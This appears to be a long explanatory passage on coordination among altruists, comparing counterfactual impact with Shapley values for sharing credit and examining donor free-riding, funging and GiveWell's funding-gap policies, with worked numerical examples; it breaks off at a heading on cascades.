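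If nothing distinguishes the people, they can choose at random. In the small example, the best random plan is for each person to push with a probability of 80%, which gives 3.2 units on average. Once Whiff does this, the average is 3.2 whatever Poof chooses. Act consequentialism therefore permits Poof to randomise but gives him no particular reason to, while under Regan's theory he randomises because that is his part in the plan.

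The views come apart when B offers only the ten-person project worth 12 units. If Nadia leaves A she gives up a little under 1 unit of good, so going to B pays on average if she sees more than about a 7% chance that exactly nine others will go. If all twenty think that the chance is lower, they will all enter A and do 3.7 units less good than if they had split evenly. Her best choice then depends on the other nineteen:

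| The other nineteen | Greaves | Regan | Dietz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly nine will certainly enter B | Enter B | Enter B | Enter B |
| None will enter B, whatever she does | Enter A | Enter A | Enter A, although the group is failing in its obligation |
| Nine would enter B if they trusted the rest to | Enter B if the chance of exactly nine is above 7%, and otherwise try to organise them | Enter B if all ten recognise one another as willing | Enter B as her part in the best plan, if she expects the others to do theirs |

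The advice really differs only in the last row, and the difference is large only when the people involved can't communicate. If they can, organising the team would recover the whole loss, which equals what about four newcomers add when all twenty enter A. An individual calculation that includes organising as an option will usually favour it. But if Nadia can't contact the others and puts the chance at 3%, she should choose A under Greaves's method. She could choose B under team reasoning, but only if she has grounds for expecting the others to reason the same way, and those grounds would also raise her estimate above 3%.

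In the first row, the views differ only over why Nadia should go. Hayward (2023) thinks the explanation matters, and argues in *Doing Our “Best”?* that altruists who all follow individual reasons often do worse than those who follow team reasons, so utilitarians should treat both kinds of reason as fundamental. On this view, Nadia's reason to do her part in the project isn't just a rule of thumb for maximising her own impact. Greaves gives thinking about the group a more modest role, since people may judge the value of a small contribution more accurately if they imagine a million others making it too.

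## Counterfactual impact and Shapley values as ways to share credit

Suppose Nadia and nine others do enter cause B and finish the project worth 12 units. Each can truthfully say that the project would have failed without them. If a funder adds up their claimed impact, the total is 120 units.

Each claim is correct as a statement of counterfactual impact, which is the value of the world with a person's action minus its value without it. The Shapley value divides the 12 units among the ten people. If they join the project one at a time in a random order, the first nine add nothing and the tenth adds 12 units. Nadia has a one in ten chance of being the tenth, so her Shapley value, which is her average contribution, is 1.2 units.

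In general, let v(S) be the value that a group S would produce on its own, and let N be everybody who takes part, n people in all. For a member i:

Counterfactual impact of i = v(N) − v(N without i)

Shapley value of i = the sum, over every group S that leaves i out, of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham teach this form of the Shapley value in *The Shapley Value*, part of their course on game theory. |S| is the number of people in S, and an exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1. The last bracket is what i adds to the group S. The fraction in front of it is the proportion of all arrival orders in which exactly the people in S arrive before i. Counterfactual impact uses only the case in which i arrives last.

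### Four requirements

Jackson and colleagues also state the theorem that makes the Shapley value attractive. It is the only way of dividing credit that meets all of these requirements:

1. The shares add up to the total.
2. Two people who would add the same amount to every group get equal shares.
3. Someone who adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
4. If the same people take part in two projects, each person's credit for the pair is the sum of their credit for each.

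Shapley combined the first and third requirements, so his own list, given in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* entry, has three items. Counterfactual impact meets every requirement except the first.

The other three requirements do not determine how to share credit without the fourth. Suppose an organisation has one post worth 100 units and three equally good applicants who would otherwise do nothing. Giving the organisation all 100 units and the applicants none would satisfy the other three requirements. The Shapley value gives the organisation 75 units, because it adds 100 unless it arrives before all three applicants, and gives each applicant 8.3. Someone who thinks that easily replaced applicants deserve no credit could therefore reject the fourth requirement. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, makes this harder by proving that the requirement only needs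 to hold across projects that can be built from the original project and the versions of it with some members missing.

### Twelve dollars to raise ten

80,000 Hours gives an example of what goes wrong when donors rely on counterfactual impact. GiveWell does the research, and The Life You Can Save promotes it. Together they raise $10 for charity, none of which would have been given without both groups. Each group costs $6 to run, and a dollar raised is worth the same as a dollar spent.

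GiveWell's counterfactual impact is $10, so paying its $6 costs looks worthwhile. The same is true of The Life You Can Save. If donors fund both, they spend $12 to raise $10. Each group's Shapley value is $5, which is less than its costs, so donors who go by Shapley values fund neither and avoid the $2 loss.

80,000 Hours sees no conceptual mistake in crediting each group with the full $10, because counterfactual impacts need not add up to the total. The problem is how donors use the figures. A donor to The Life You Can Save gets $10 for $6 if GiveWell's research goes ahead and nothing if it doesn't, so on average the gift is worth more than it costs only if the chance of the research is above 60%. If two donors are each sure that the other will give, both will give, and then, like Whiff and Poof, neither can improve the outcome by changing course alone.

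The opposite problem arises if either group could have raised the $10 by itself. Each then has a counterfactual impact of zero, because the other would have raised the money. The Shapley value is still $5 each, which seems fairer. But if each group costs $6, a donor who funds only groups whose Shapley value exceeds their cost will again fund neither, although funding one would gain $4. If each group costs $4, this donor will fund both and pay $8 for something available for $4.

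Finally, suppose both groups are necessary but GiveWell has already done its research. The Life You Can Save can now turn $6 into $10. 80,000 Hours says that a donor should be willing to pay it up to $10, since the cost of the research is sunk. A donor who credits it with a $5 share will refuse to give the $6, and the community loses $4. The Shapley value gives the right answer if the donor treats the research as given and The Life You Can Save as the only player. Its Shapley value is then $10, the same as its counterfactual impact.

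| Situation | Counterfactual impact | Shapley value | Best use of donors' money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups necessary | $10 each | $5 each | Fund neither |
| Either group sufficient | $0 each | $5 each | Fund one, for a gain of $4 |
| Both necessary, research already paid for | $10 for promotion | $5 for promotion, or $10 if redrawn | Fund promotion, for a gain of $4 |

Neither counterfactual impact nor the Shapley value always gives the right answer when a donor simply compares it with the cost. Donors can get the right answer by treating the groups as a single entity, comparing the possible plans and leaving out money already spent. 80,000 Hours recommends evaluating the groups together where donors risk overpaying, as GiveWell usually did when it counted every organisation's costs in its estimates for malaria nets. However, this method can miss real opportunities to draw in money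 that another group would have spent on something worse.

80,000 Hours doubts that donors overpay like this very often, because organisations discount their own results. It usually assumes that the career changes it prompts would have happened anyway, one to three years later. Giving What We Can has assumed that people would have given about 70% of the pledged money anyway. Both organisations are judging their own work, so their estimates are weak evidence that the discounts are large enough.

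### The case for Shapley values

*Shapley values* (2019), by the researcher Nuño Sempere, makes the longest argument for replacing counterfactual impact. Its opening example has two donors, Alice and Bob, with $1,000 each. Together they can fund a project that does 15 units of good, or each can fund a separate project that does 10. If both choose the joint project, each has a counterfactual impact of 15, since neither can fund it alone, compared with 10 for a separate project. Donors who want the largest counterfactual impact therefore favour the joint project, although the separate ones do 20 units in total. Each donor's Shapley value is 7.5 in the joint project and 10 in a separate one, so donors who want the largest Shapley value would choose the separate projects.

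He gives a larger version with twenty people. Each can either join a project that is worth 100 units and needs all twenty, or produce 10 units alone. If the other nineteen have joined, joining has a counterfactual impact of 100 units, compared with 10 for working alone, but the twenty would produce 200 units in total by working separately.

The newsletter essay *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* discusses a similar case, in which four people could save 100 lives together or 50 each on their own. It claims that every such apparent counterexample "dissolves" once people consider the counterfactuals carefully. This is only partly right. In Sempere's version, joining is better only if there is a more than 10% chance that all nineteen others will join. If the others decide independently, each has to be at least 89% likely to join. Someone with no particular reason to be that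 confident would work alone, and if everyone reasons like this, the twenty will produce their 200 units. But if all twenty already work on the joint project, each correctly calculates that leaving would lose 100 units and gain 10, so they stay.

Sempere also objects that counterfactual impact rewards people for going last. Alice could wait until Bob has paid his half of the joint project and then claim all 15 units for her $1,000. If a government builds vaccination clinics that few people visit, a charity that sends out reminders can claim every additional vaccination. If the charity had been ready first, the government could claim them instead. Shapley values are the same in both cases because they average over every possible order.

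Sempere's examples are even more persuasive when any one of several people would have been enough. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero, while the Shapley value gives each of them half the credit. Sempere also applies this to harm, imagining ten people who all replicate and release GPT-2, an early language model, when the first release does all the damage. Each has a counterfactual impact of zero because the other nine would have done it anyway, but by Shapley values each is responsible for a tenth of the harm.

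### Decisions that others have already made

In *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, Parfit (1984) rejected the "share-of-the-total" view, which credits each participant with a fixed fraction of what the group achieves. He argued that people should judge an act by the difference it makes compared with the alternatives. In one of his examples, 100 miners are trapped underground, and four people can raise them to the surface by standing on a platform. Five people are available, and one of them could instead save ten other lives alone. If all five stand on the platform, each gets a fifth of the credit, or 20 lives. The fifth person may stay because 20 is more than 10, and the ten others will die even though four people were enough to save the miners.

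The Shapley value can give the right answer here, but only if each possible group's value is the most lives its members could save. The fifth person's Shapley value is then 28 lives if she is free to go elsewhere and 20 if she has to stay on the platform. Calculating this requires finding the best plan for each group, including the group of all five, and in that group's best plan she already goes to save the ten.

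If Bob has already paid his $1,000 towards the joint project, Alice can complete it and do 15 units of good, or fund her own project and do 10 while Bob's money goes to waste. If she compares her Shapley share of the joint project, 7.5, with the 10 from her own, she will choose her own and do less good. Defenders of Shapley values reply that this misuses the method, because Bob is no longer a player. That seems right, but it means that Alice must know which decisions are still open before she can use the Shapley value. Once she is the only one left to decide, her Shapley value equals her counterfactual impact.

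In *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, David Manheim (2023) agrees with the philosopher Toby Ord that the method applies while other people's decisions are still "live". He thinks they usually are, because large funders meet the same partners year after year. If a funder waits for others to commit this year, they will have adjusted by the next. Manheim objects to the phrase "non-EA money", which members of the movement use for funds they would like outsiders to spend so that the movement can save its own. He thinks that when the movement shares a goal with outsiders, such as preventing pandemics, it should care about the total good done.

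### Three vaccine teams

Manheim's main example is the COVID-19 vaccines developed by AstraZeneca, Pfizer and Moderna. In hindsight, each company could seem to have made little difference, because the other two would still have produced good vaccines. He then supposes that three teams each have an independent 50% chance of success. Each team has a 12.5% chance of being the only one to succeed, so the three counterfactual impacts add up to 37.5% of the value of a vaccine, although the chance that at least one team succeeds is 87.5%. Manheim concludes that investors who relied on these counterfactual impacts would undervalue the work.

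Several readers objected in the comments on his post. One pointed out that 12.5% is the right figure only for a team that knows the other two will go ahead. If all three teams drop out because of it, the figure no longer applies to any of them. The reader proposed that teams with a shared goal decide together how many should proceed. They would then be acting as one agent and would not have to divide the credit.

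The reader's example has a vaccine worth 8 units and a cost of 2 units per team:

| Teams that go ahead | Expected value | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | 6 | 1 |

One or two teams would be best. But each of the three teams has a Shapley value of 7 ÷ 3, or about 2.3 units, which is more than its cost of 2. If every team whose share exceeds its cost goes ahead, all three will, and half the possible gain will be lost. Vasco Grilo replied that a share above cost shows only that going ahead is better than doing nothing, and that teams should also compare it with other uses of their money. That is true, but the third team still can't tell from its Shapley value that it would add only 1 unit at a cost of 2.

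Manheim answered that counterfactual reasoning fails when a working vaccine is worth only about three times the funding bar, since investors would then fund nobody. Suppose the vaccine is worth 3 units and each team costs 1. A team that assumes the other two will go ahead expects to add 0.375 units and drops out, as Manheim says. But its Shapley value is 0.875, which is also below its cost, so it drops out on that calculation too. The best plan is to fund one team, for an average net gain of 0.5 units.

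Another reader made the general objection that the sum of everybody's Shapley values is just the total good done, so people trying to maximise that sum don't need to work out the shares. But if each person tries to maximise their own share, the reader argued, the group can do worse than it otherwise would. Manheim accepted that Shapley values were "the wrong tool" for this purpose, but said that the advice to model counterfactuals better amounted to telling people to get the correct answer.

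### Freed-up resources

The advice can be made more specific. 80,000 Hours returns to Amy, who is considering a job that Bob might otherwise take, and proposes this formula:

Amy's impact = value of the job − (chance that Bob would have taken it × value of the job) + value of the resources she frees up

Suppose the job is worth 10 units, and there is an 80% chance that Bob would take it if Amy didn't. If he doesn't take it, he will do 6 units of good elsewhere. If Amy corrects only for Bob's availability, her impact is 10 − 8 = 2 units, which is less than the 5 she would add in another job. But if she takes the first job, there is also an 80% chance that she frees Bob to do his 6 units, which adds 4.8. Her impact is then 6.8 units, so she should take the first job.

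Adding up what both people do gives the same result. If Amy takes the job, she and Bob together do 16 units. If she goes elsewhere, she does 5 units and Bob does 9.2 on average, for a total of 14.2. The difference is 1.8 units, the same as between 6.8 and 5. So the formula gives Amy's counterfactual impact when she includes Bob's response in the counterfactual.

80,000 Hours leaves out the extra term when it evaluates its own work, to be conservative. When it counts the people it persuaded to take the Giving What We Can pledge, it excludes those whom another group would have persuaded, but it does not count whatever that group did with the time it saved. This is a reasonable precaution in an organisation's claims about itself, but leaving out the term would be a mistake in Amy's decision.

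### Who counts as a contributor

80,000 Hours worries that an equal split depends on how people define the contributors. If The Life You Can Save divided into two teams that were both necessary, GiveWell's research would become one of three contributions to the $10. An equal split would then give the two teams $6.67 in total, instead of the $5 that the undivided organisation received. The Shapley value has the same defect, because it also gives a third to each of three necessary players.

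Sempere acknowledges this and shows how much it can matter with an invented example. An Indian state of 10 million people spends $60 million to vaccinate 30% of them, and a charity spends $100,000 on reminders that raise the figure to 35%. If the government counts as one player, it and the charity split the credit for the additional 500,000 vaccinations equally, and the charity's cost per vaccination is $0.40. If the government counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity's share falls to an eleventh and its cost rises to $2.20. The charity is cheaper than the government by a factor of about 46 in the first case and 8 in the second. The ranking of two charities could easily depend on how many agencies each works with.

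The same sensitivity affects the price of saving a life. If a donor, the charity that distributes nets, GiveWell and the philosopher who made the idea popular are all necessary, a $5,000 gift gets credit for saving a quarter of a life. Sempere infers that a life costs $20,000 when each of the four spends $5,000. That holds only if all four must spend the money again for each further life. A philosopher's book and a finished research report already exist for the next donor, as GiveWell's research did in the earlier example.

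It is also unclear where the list of necessary contributors stops. A commenter on *An interactive Shapley value explainer* gives the example of a flame, which requires both striking a match and oxygen in the air. Because both are necessary, they have equal Shapley values, but most people would call striking the match the cause because oxygen is nearly always present. The commenter suggests giving more weight to unlikely contributions. This fits ordinary ideas about credit, but each share would then depend on an estimate of how likely each contribution was.

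Shapley values are also hard to calculate. Twenty people can form more than a million groups, and thirty can form more than a billion. Sempere, who built an online calculator for small cases, notes that computers can approximate the values by sampling. Estimating the inputs is harder, because they include what each group would have achieved on its own, and most of those groups never existed.

### Paying people for what they achieved

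Most of these difficulties matter less when the work is finished and somebody has to divide a reward. 80,000 Hours describes one proposal, certificates of impact, which people who have done something useful would sell to donors at auction. If GiveWell and The Life You Can Save each sold certificates for the full $10, donors would pay up to $20 for it. If either group could have raised the money alone, buyers who paid only for counterfactual impact would pay nothing, so neither group would have had a reason to try. Payments based on Shapley values would total $10 in both cases.

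80,000 Hours considered several other ways of dividing the money. Bargaining would favour whichever organisation was rich enough to walk away, and dividing in proportion to cost would reward waste. It settled for using judgement, but had not yet evaluated Shapley values. Shapley values compare well with these alternatives if everyone agrees beforehand who the contributors are. Otherwise, organisations have a reason to split into as many necessary parts as they can to increase their share.

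Unequal costs need separate treatment. Suppose that two groups are both necessary for a result worth 12 units, and that one spends 2 units on it and the other 8. The result is worth more than the 10 units spent, but a Shapley share of 6 won't cover the second group's costs. The solution is to repay both groups' costs and then divide the remaining 2 units between them. Donors who want to divide costs among themselves face a related problem and have developed their own rules for it.

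The Shapley value can also give surprising results when used to reward staff. Sempere reports that when seven otherwise idle applicants compete for a post worth 100 units, the organisation's value is 85.7 and each applicant's is 2.4. These are the figures for six applicants, and with seven they are 87.5 and 1.8. Sempere concludes that most of the credit belongs to whoever created the post. This split would be a poor guide to salaries if the applicants had good alternatives, as people usually do in a movement with many unfilled jobs.

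### Entry into a crowded cause

Sempere offers an informal proof that if everyone seeks the greatest Shapley value per dollar, the community does as much good as it can with its money. His examples support this, because in each of them people were joining projects that required more of them than they were worth. It doesn't hold in general when returns diminish. Grilo's model of 2023 makes the reason clear. N people work on a problem worth V, and each has an independent probability p of solving it. Then:

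Counterfactual impact of each = V × p × (1 − p)^(N − 1)

Shapley value of each = V × [1 − (1 − p)^N] ÷ N

The Shapley value is the total expected value divided by the number of people. For a problem worth 1,000 units, with a 1% chance of success per person:

| People working on the problem | Counterfactual impact of each | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 9.1 | 9.6 |
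| 100 | 3.7 | 6.3 |
| 500 | 0.07 | 2.0 |

Grilo relates this to neglectedness, which he measures as 1 ÷ N. When a problem is neglected relative to how easy it is (p × N is well below 1), counterfactual impact and the Shapley value are nearly equal. Once the problem is crowded, the Shapley value falls in proportion to neglectedness, while counterfactual impact drops almost to zero. Grilo infers that counterfactual estimates will understate Shapley cost-effectiveness in a community where many people might work on the same thing.

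Counterfactual impact, the lower figure, is the useful one for somebody deciding whether to enter. Suppose that each person could do 3 units of good elsewhere. The best number of people to work on the problem is then 120, since the next would add slightly less than 3 units. But the Shapley value is still above 3, so people who go by it will keep entering until there are 319. The 199 extra people add about 259 units of good, when they could have done 597 elsewhere. The Shapley value credits each of them with an average share of the total, most of which earlier entrants produced, just as boats keep joining an overfished ground while the average catch still covers their costs.

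The effect is milder in the example of the twenty newcomers. If they reach the ideal split of 14 in A and 6 in B, the Shapley value of a newcomer is about 0.93 in A and 0.89 in B, so people who compare shares will move to A until the split is 16 and 4. The total is then about 0.06 units below the ideal, compared with 0.54 below when all the newcomers entered A because its marginal return was higher at the start. So choosing by Shapley value works better than choosing by marginal return while ignoring the other newcomers, but worse than choosing by marginal return after predicting their choices correctly. It also requires the same prediction, because calculating a share of 16 people's work requires knowing that there will be 16.

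If cause B offers only the ten-person project, Nadia's Shapley value from joining as the tenth member is 1.2 units, against about 0.95 in A, so either measure would give her a reason to join. Neither would give people a reason to start the project, and Shapley values would lead two more people to join than it needs. With twelve newcomers on the project, each would have 1 unit of credit, still more than in A, although the project would lose nothing if two of them left.

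## Free-riding and cost-sharing among donors

Two donors can agree that a charity should be fully funded and still each want the other to pay. Suppose Alice and Bob have $1 million each and both rank the same malaria charity first, but it can use only $1 million. Alice's second choice is a deworming charity, and Bob's is a cancer charity. Each thinks $1 million would do 3 units of good at the malaria charity, 2 at their own second choice and 0 at the other's.

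If both offer money now, they split the gap and have $500,000 each left for their second choices, so each values the outcome at 4 units. If Alice gives now and Bob waits, he sees that the gap has closed and gives his whole million to the cancer charity. He values that outcome at 5 units and she values it at 3. If both wait, one of them has to pay at the end of the year, and each is equally likely to be the one who does. The charity loses 0.5 units from the delay, so each expects 3.5.

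| Units counted by Alice, then Bob | Bob gives now | Bob waits |
|---|---|---|
| Alice gives now | 4, 4 | 3, 5 |
| Alice waits | 5, 3 | 3.5, 3.5 |

Whatever Bob does, Alice does better by waiting. The same is true of Bob, so both wait and lose half a unit each. 80,000 Hours describes this as playing "donor of last resort". It takes up charity leaders' time, prevents charities from making some plans and leads them to hold larger reserves. It also makes donors less candid, since each hopes to persuade the others to pay.

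Bob's response to Alice's gift is an example of funging. If the delay loses more than 1 unit of value, Alice would rather pay than have both of them wait, but she would still prefer Bob to pay. Each may then give to their own second choice, trusting the other to fill the gap. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Philanthropic coordination* points out that the shared favourite then gets nothing. Each donor counts only 2 units in that case.

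None of this would happen if Alice and Bob agreed on the second choice as well, because it wouldn't matter whose money went where.

### Free-riding between causes

Some effective altruists argue that people who compare causes in the movement's standard way will free-ride on everybody whose values differ from theirs. In their main example, a utilitarian and an environmentalist have $1,000 each. Both value work on climate change, but the utilitarian thinks AI safety research is 50% better, and the environmentalist thinks the same of nature conservation. Neither sees much value in the other's favourite. If each funds their own favourite, the result is worth $1,500 of climate work to each of them. If both fund climate work, it is worth $2,000, a third more. With a third funder in the same position, who prefers research on ageing, co-operation would be worth twice as much to each of them as funding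 their favourites.

Donors gain more from cooperating when their favourite causes conflict. Donors on opposite sides of the abortion debate may cancel each other out, and both would do better to fund something they agree on. Even mild disagreements can become conflicts if donors pay for persuasion. For example, an environmentalist loses when a utilitarian funds a campaign that persuades climate donors to give to AI safety instead.

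When effective altruists judge how neglected a cause is, they count how much other people spend on it but not how much they value it. Many value systems support work on climate change, so governments and other donors spend heavily on it. Effective altruists then leave it to them and fund causes that fewer people want. If others copied the method, widely valued causes would lose money and everyone could end up worse off. People who make this argument are unsure what the movement should do about it, because co-operating achieves little if everybody else is already free-riding.

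The most damaging reply is that two funders gain by moving to a shared cause only if each thinks it more than 50% as good as their own favourite. A utilitarian who thinks AI safety ten times better than climate work would value $10,000 given to AI safety at $10,000, but $20,000 given jointly to climate work at only $2,000. Many effective altruists believe in differences of that size. Defenders of the argument answer that when returns diminish in every cause, there is nearly always some deal that both sides prefer, though they concede that the gain may not be worth the trouble of arranging it.

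Others doubt that the movement would have anyone to co-operate with, because the people who fund climate work don't form a body that could notice the favour and return it. It may also be that effective altruists already fund what most people want. Americans value a statistical life at about $5 million, so they should be willing to pay some $1.5 trillion to cut the risk of everyone's death by a tenth of a percentage point, far more than any government spends on this. Still, it would be a lucky coincidence if people with unusual values always picked the causes that would best serve everyone's combined values. The argument for co-operating is strongest for members who think several causes are close in value, since they give up little by choosing the one that outsiders also want.

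### A donor who disagreed with GiveWell

GiveWell faced the two-donor problem in 2014. In GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”*, co-founder Holden Karnofsky describes a donor who had privately told GiveWell that they planned to give $1 million to the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative (SCI), which treats parasitic worm infections. GiveWell thought SCI should raise at most $6.3 million in total. The donor relied on GiveWell's research but had slightly different values, and put the maximum at $8.3 million.

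If GiveWell had counted the donor's $1 million towards its target for SCI, it would have steered $1 million less to SCI from other people, and SCI would have received $6.3 million, the same as without the donor. If the donor had kept quiet and given at the end of the season, SCI would have raised $7.3 million. GiveWell set its target at the midpoint, $6.8 million, and the donor agreed. In effect, half of the gift went to SCI and the other half freed money for other charities.

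Later that month, in *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma” – part II*, GiveWell offered the same terms to everyone. If a donor thought one of GiveWell's targets was too low and reported a gift, GiveWell would raise that target by half the gift when it distributed the money other people had left to its judgement. A donor could still do better by not reporting the gift, but GiveWell expected few to bother.

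Splitting the gift works better than averaging the two targets, because averaging would reward donors for exaggerating their targets. David Barry, a commenter on Karnofsky's post, tried an average weighted by the money behind each target and got $6.77 million, close to GiveWell's answer. But he noticed that if the donor had named a target of $25 million, the same $1 million gift would have raised SCI's target by $4.35 million. Under GiveWell's rule, the donor can never move the target by more than half of what they give.

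Sempere later analysed the case with Shapley values. GiveWell and the donor each get what they could have achieved alone, plus half of what they gain by working together. A donor who wouldn't have known where to give without GiveWell's research therefore owes GiveWell more than one who would have found SCI anyway. In Sempere's worked example, the donor has no alternative, and half the value of each extra dollar at SCI belongs to GiveWell. The donor compensates GiveWell for that half by sending part of the million to GiveDirectly, which GiveWell prefers to more money for SCI. This is the same kind of compromise as GiveWell's, but it gives a reason for the proportions. However, GiveWell and the donor value outcomes differently, and Sempere found no common unit for adding up their valuations.

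### Fair shares

80,000 Hours recommends that its main donors offer to cover a share of a charity's funding gap in proportion to their total yearly giving, up to 50% of the charity's budget so that it doesn't depend on one person. If everyone does this, gaps close quickly and nobody gains by hiding their interest.

Proportional shares ignore how much each donor cares. Cotton-Barratt and Leather looked for the split that two donors would reach by bargaining:

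A's share of the gap = (1 + t_A − t_B) ÷ 2

Here t_A is the value that donor A puts on a dollar to the shared favourite, on a scale where a dollar to A's second choice is worth 1 and a dollar to B's second choice is worth 0. The formula applies once each donor has covered whatever the other can't afford, and it limits each share to between 0 and 100%. Alice and Bob both have a t of 1.5, so they pay half each. If Bob's were only 1.1, he would pay 30% and Alice 70%. The weakness is that Bob can lower his share by claiming to value the favourite less than he does. Cotton-Barratt and Leather call the work preliminary, and it covers only two donors.

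A foundation cannot bargain with a crowd of individual donors. In GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015), Good Ventures could have filled every funding gap at the recommended charities by itself, but then individuals would have had no reason to give those charities tens of millions of dollars. Karnofsky considered three policies. Good Ventures could wait until individuals had given and then fill the remaining gaps, so a $1,000 gift would add nothing to the charity's budget. It could match gifts, so that $1,000 would add $2,000, but then individuals would decide how much the foundation gave and to which charities. Or it could commit in advance to a fixed share regardless of what individuals did, so that $1,000 would add $1,000.

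GiveWell chose the fixed share. It recommended that Good Ventures pay for everything in the most urgent category, which came to $24.9 million, and give more if needed to cover half the cost of all the opportunities GiveWell considered excellent for individual donors. Half came to $44.4 million. Open Philanthropy (2016), as Coefficient Giving was then called, asked the economist Nageeb Ali about the policy. He had never heard of it but thought it defensible, partly because GiveWell didn't have to negotiate with each donor.

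In *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding*, Hoffman objected that Good Ventures was holding money back to guard against a tactic that other donors hadn't used. He also thought that if donors split costs in proportion to their wealth, Good Ventures would owe more than 80%. According to *How should large donors coordinate with small donors*, Karnofsky replied that GiveWell expected individual giving to grow, but to grow less if one foundation always covered the full cost. That is a reasonable motive, but it means leaving good opportunities unfunded now for the sake of donors who may not come.

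*Annual 'splitting' of funding gaps can be partial funging* (2016) argues that fixed shares also fail to stop funging when gaps last more than a year. Suppose a large funder pays half of whatever gap it finds each year, and the rest carries over. A $1,000 gift makes next year's gap $1,000 smaller, so the funder gives $500 less. The year after, it gives $250 less, then $125 less, until its total giving has fallen by nearly $1,000. GiveWell dropped the policy in 2016, and Good Ventures began to give according to a budget that didn't depend on the size of the gaps.

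### Thresholds, pools and linked groups

80,000 Hours' other rule is that a donor who finds an opportunity clearly above the community's bar should fund it until the gap closes or they have paid half. Donors then need to compare each charity only with the bar, so they can specialise in what they know. But the rule puts the cost on whoever finds the opportunity first. If Alice finds the malaria charity before Bob, she pays and he doesn't, which is the outcome that made both of them wait. This evens out if they find good charities equally often, but not if Bob stops looking or they disagree about where the bar is. 80,000 Hours suggests combining the rules, so that donors look for opportunities above the bar in their own field and then split the cost with anyone else who is interested.

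Pooling donations removes the temptation to wait, since a fund's managers decide once for all its donors, but the problem remains between the pool and donors outside it. For its own pool in 2014, GiveWell imagined a donor called Barbara who gives $10,000 to the Against Malaria Foundation in early December. If that charity then reaches its funding maximum, GiveWell sends the pooled money elsewhere, and Barbara has in effect funded charities she never chose. Members of the pool with unusual second choices also have a reason to leave.

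*Coordinating Charitable Donations with Leontief Preferences* (Brandt, Greger and colleagues, 2023) describes a way of dividing a pool of donations in which no donor or group of donors can gain by misstating what they want. It works for donors who each want a certain balance between charities and judge the result by whichever charity falls furthest short of it. But Alice and Bob, like most people who try to maximise the good they do, would accept a smaller budget for one charity in exchange for a large enough increase in another's.

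Evaluating linked charities together, as 80,000 Hours recommends, doesn't settle which donor pays which charity. Joint evaluation works better for savings, where donors who invest now and give later can treat their holdings as one portfolio. If a large donor's wealth is mostly Facebook stock, the others should avoid that stock.

### Patient and impatient funders

Donors who agree on the charity may still disagree on when to give. Trammell (2024), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, models two funders of the same good who differ only in how much they discount the future. Each has a fixed budget to spend or invest at any time and cares about total spending on the good, whoever it comes from. Real donors do differ in this way. Trammell cites a survey of effective altruists in which 44% of 377 respondents didn't discount the future for its own sake, while 10%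 discounted it by 5% a year or more.

The patient funder sees that the impatient funder is spending more on the present than he would like her to, so by his own values he can do more good by investing his money for later. She knows that he will cover the later years, so she has no reason to save for them. She therefore pays for everything up to a certain date, and he pays for everything after it. Even a slight difference in patience leads to this complete division. If both had the same discount rate, they could split the cost of every year in any proportion.

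The impatient funder has an advantage, because the patient one will take over once she has spent everything. Suppose that each has $50 million, that investments earn 5% a year and that each doubling of yearly spending does the same amount of good. The impatient funder discounts the future at 4% a year and the patient one at 1%. Her money would last 40 years if both had to fix their plans at the start, but it lasts only about 27 when each can respond to the other. When it runs out, spending drops overnight from $4.0 million a year to $1.9 million, and both would have preferred a smoother path. Trammell shows that they could agree on one and keep to it, provided each can see what the other spends and will go back to the old pattern if the other cheats.

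American charitable foundations must pay out at least 5% of their assets each year. He finds that such a rule makes a patient funder add money to years that others already cover, leaving less for the years they neglect. As the funder's share of the total budget shrinks towards zero, the rule harms the funder nearly as much as confiscation would. A cap on spending never does comparable harm to an impatient funder.

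The patient funder eventually spends his whole budget on the public good, though he may look like a free rider while he waits. Real funders may doubt that he will spend it, and Trammell notes that impatient donors with this doubt would spend as though they were alone. The model also leaves out risky investments and assumes that all funders know each other's preferences, so it is better at explaining why patient donors wait than at predicting when they should start spending.

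### Giving beside a dominant funder

Someone with $1,000 to give in a cause where one funder pays for most of the work should find out how that funder sets its grants. Let f be the fraction of a gift that the funder offsets:

Good done = (1 − f) × good done at the charity + f × good done by what the funder supports instead

Suppose that $1,000 does 10 units of good at a well-known charity, while the funder's next-best grant does 6 units per $1,000. If the funder offsets 70% of outside gifts, a donor's $1,000 to the charity does 7.2 units. The donor would then do more good by giving to a small project that the funder has never considered and that does 8 units per $1,000. If the funder offsets only 30%, the gift to the charity does 8.8 units and is the better choice.

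The offset fraction of a gift is low when the funder announces its grants before other people give, as Good Ventures did in 2014 at GiveWell's request. It rises over several years, because funders consider past gifts when judging how much more a charity can use. A donor who shares the funder's values loses little, since the offset money goes to something almost as good. Donors who don't share those values have more reason to support work the funder won't pay for, or charities where it pays for no more than half the budget.

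Small donors can also do better than the funder's last grant if they know something the funder doesn't. *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding* argues that a giant foundation is in a much worse position to spend its last dollar than small donors with similar judgement, and should give money to people it trusts to donate as they see fit. A donor who knows a new organisation's founders, or works in a field where the funder has no staff, should start there. Donors without such knowledge can reasonably follow the funder's recommendations and accept that part of their gift will free up money for the funder's next choice.

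## How conformity leads to overshoot

A donor who follows a large funder's recommendations benefits from its research without adding any of their own. This does no harm when a few people do it, but if most of a community does, hundreds of people may enter a cause because of what two or three people once concluded. Economists call it herding when people copy others' choices instead of acting on their own evidence. Herding can lead to overshoot, in which a cause has drawn so many people or so much money that the next person or dollar would do more good elsewhere.

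### How a cascade starts

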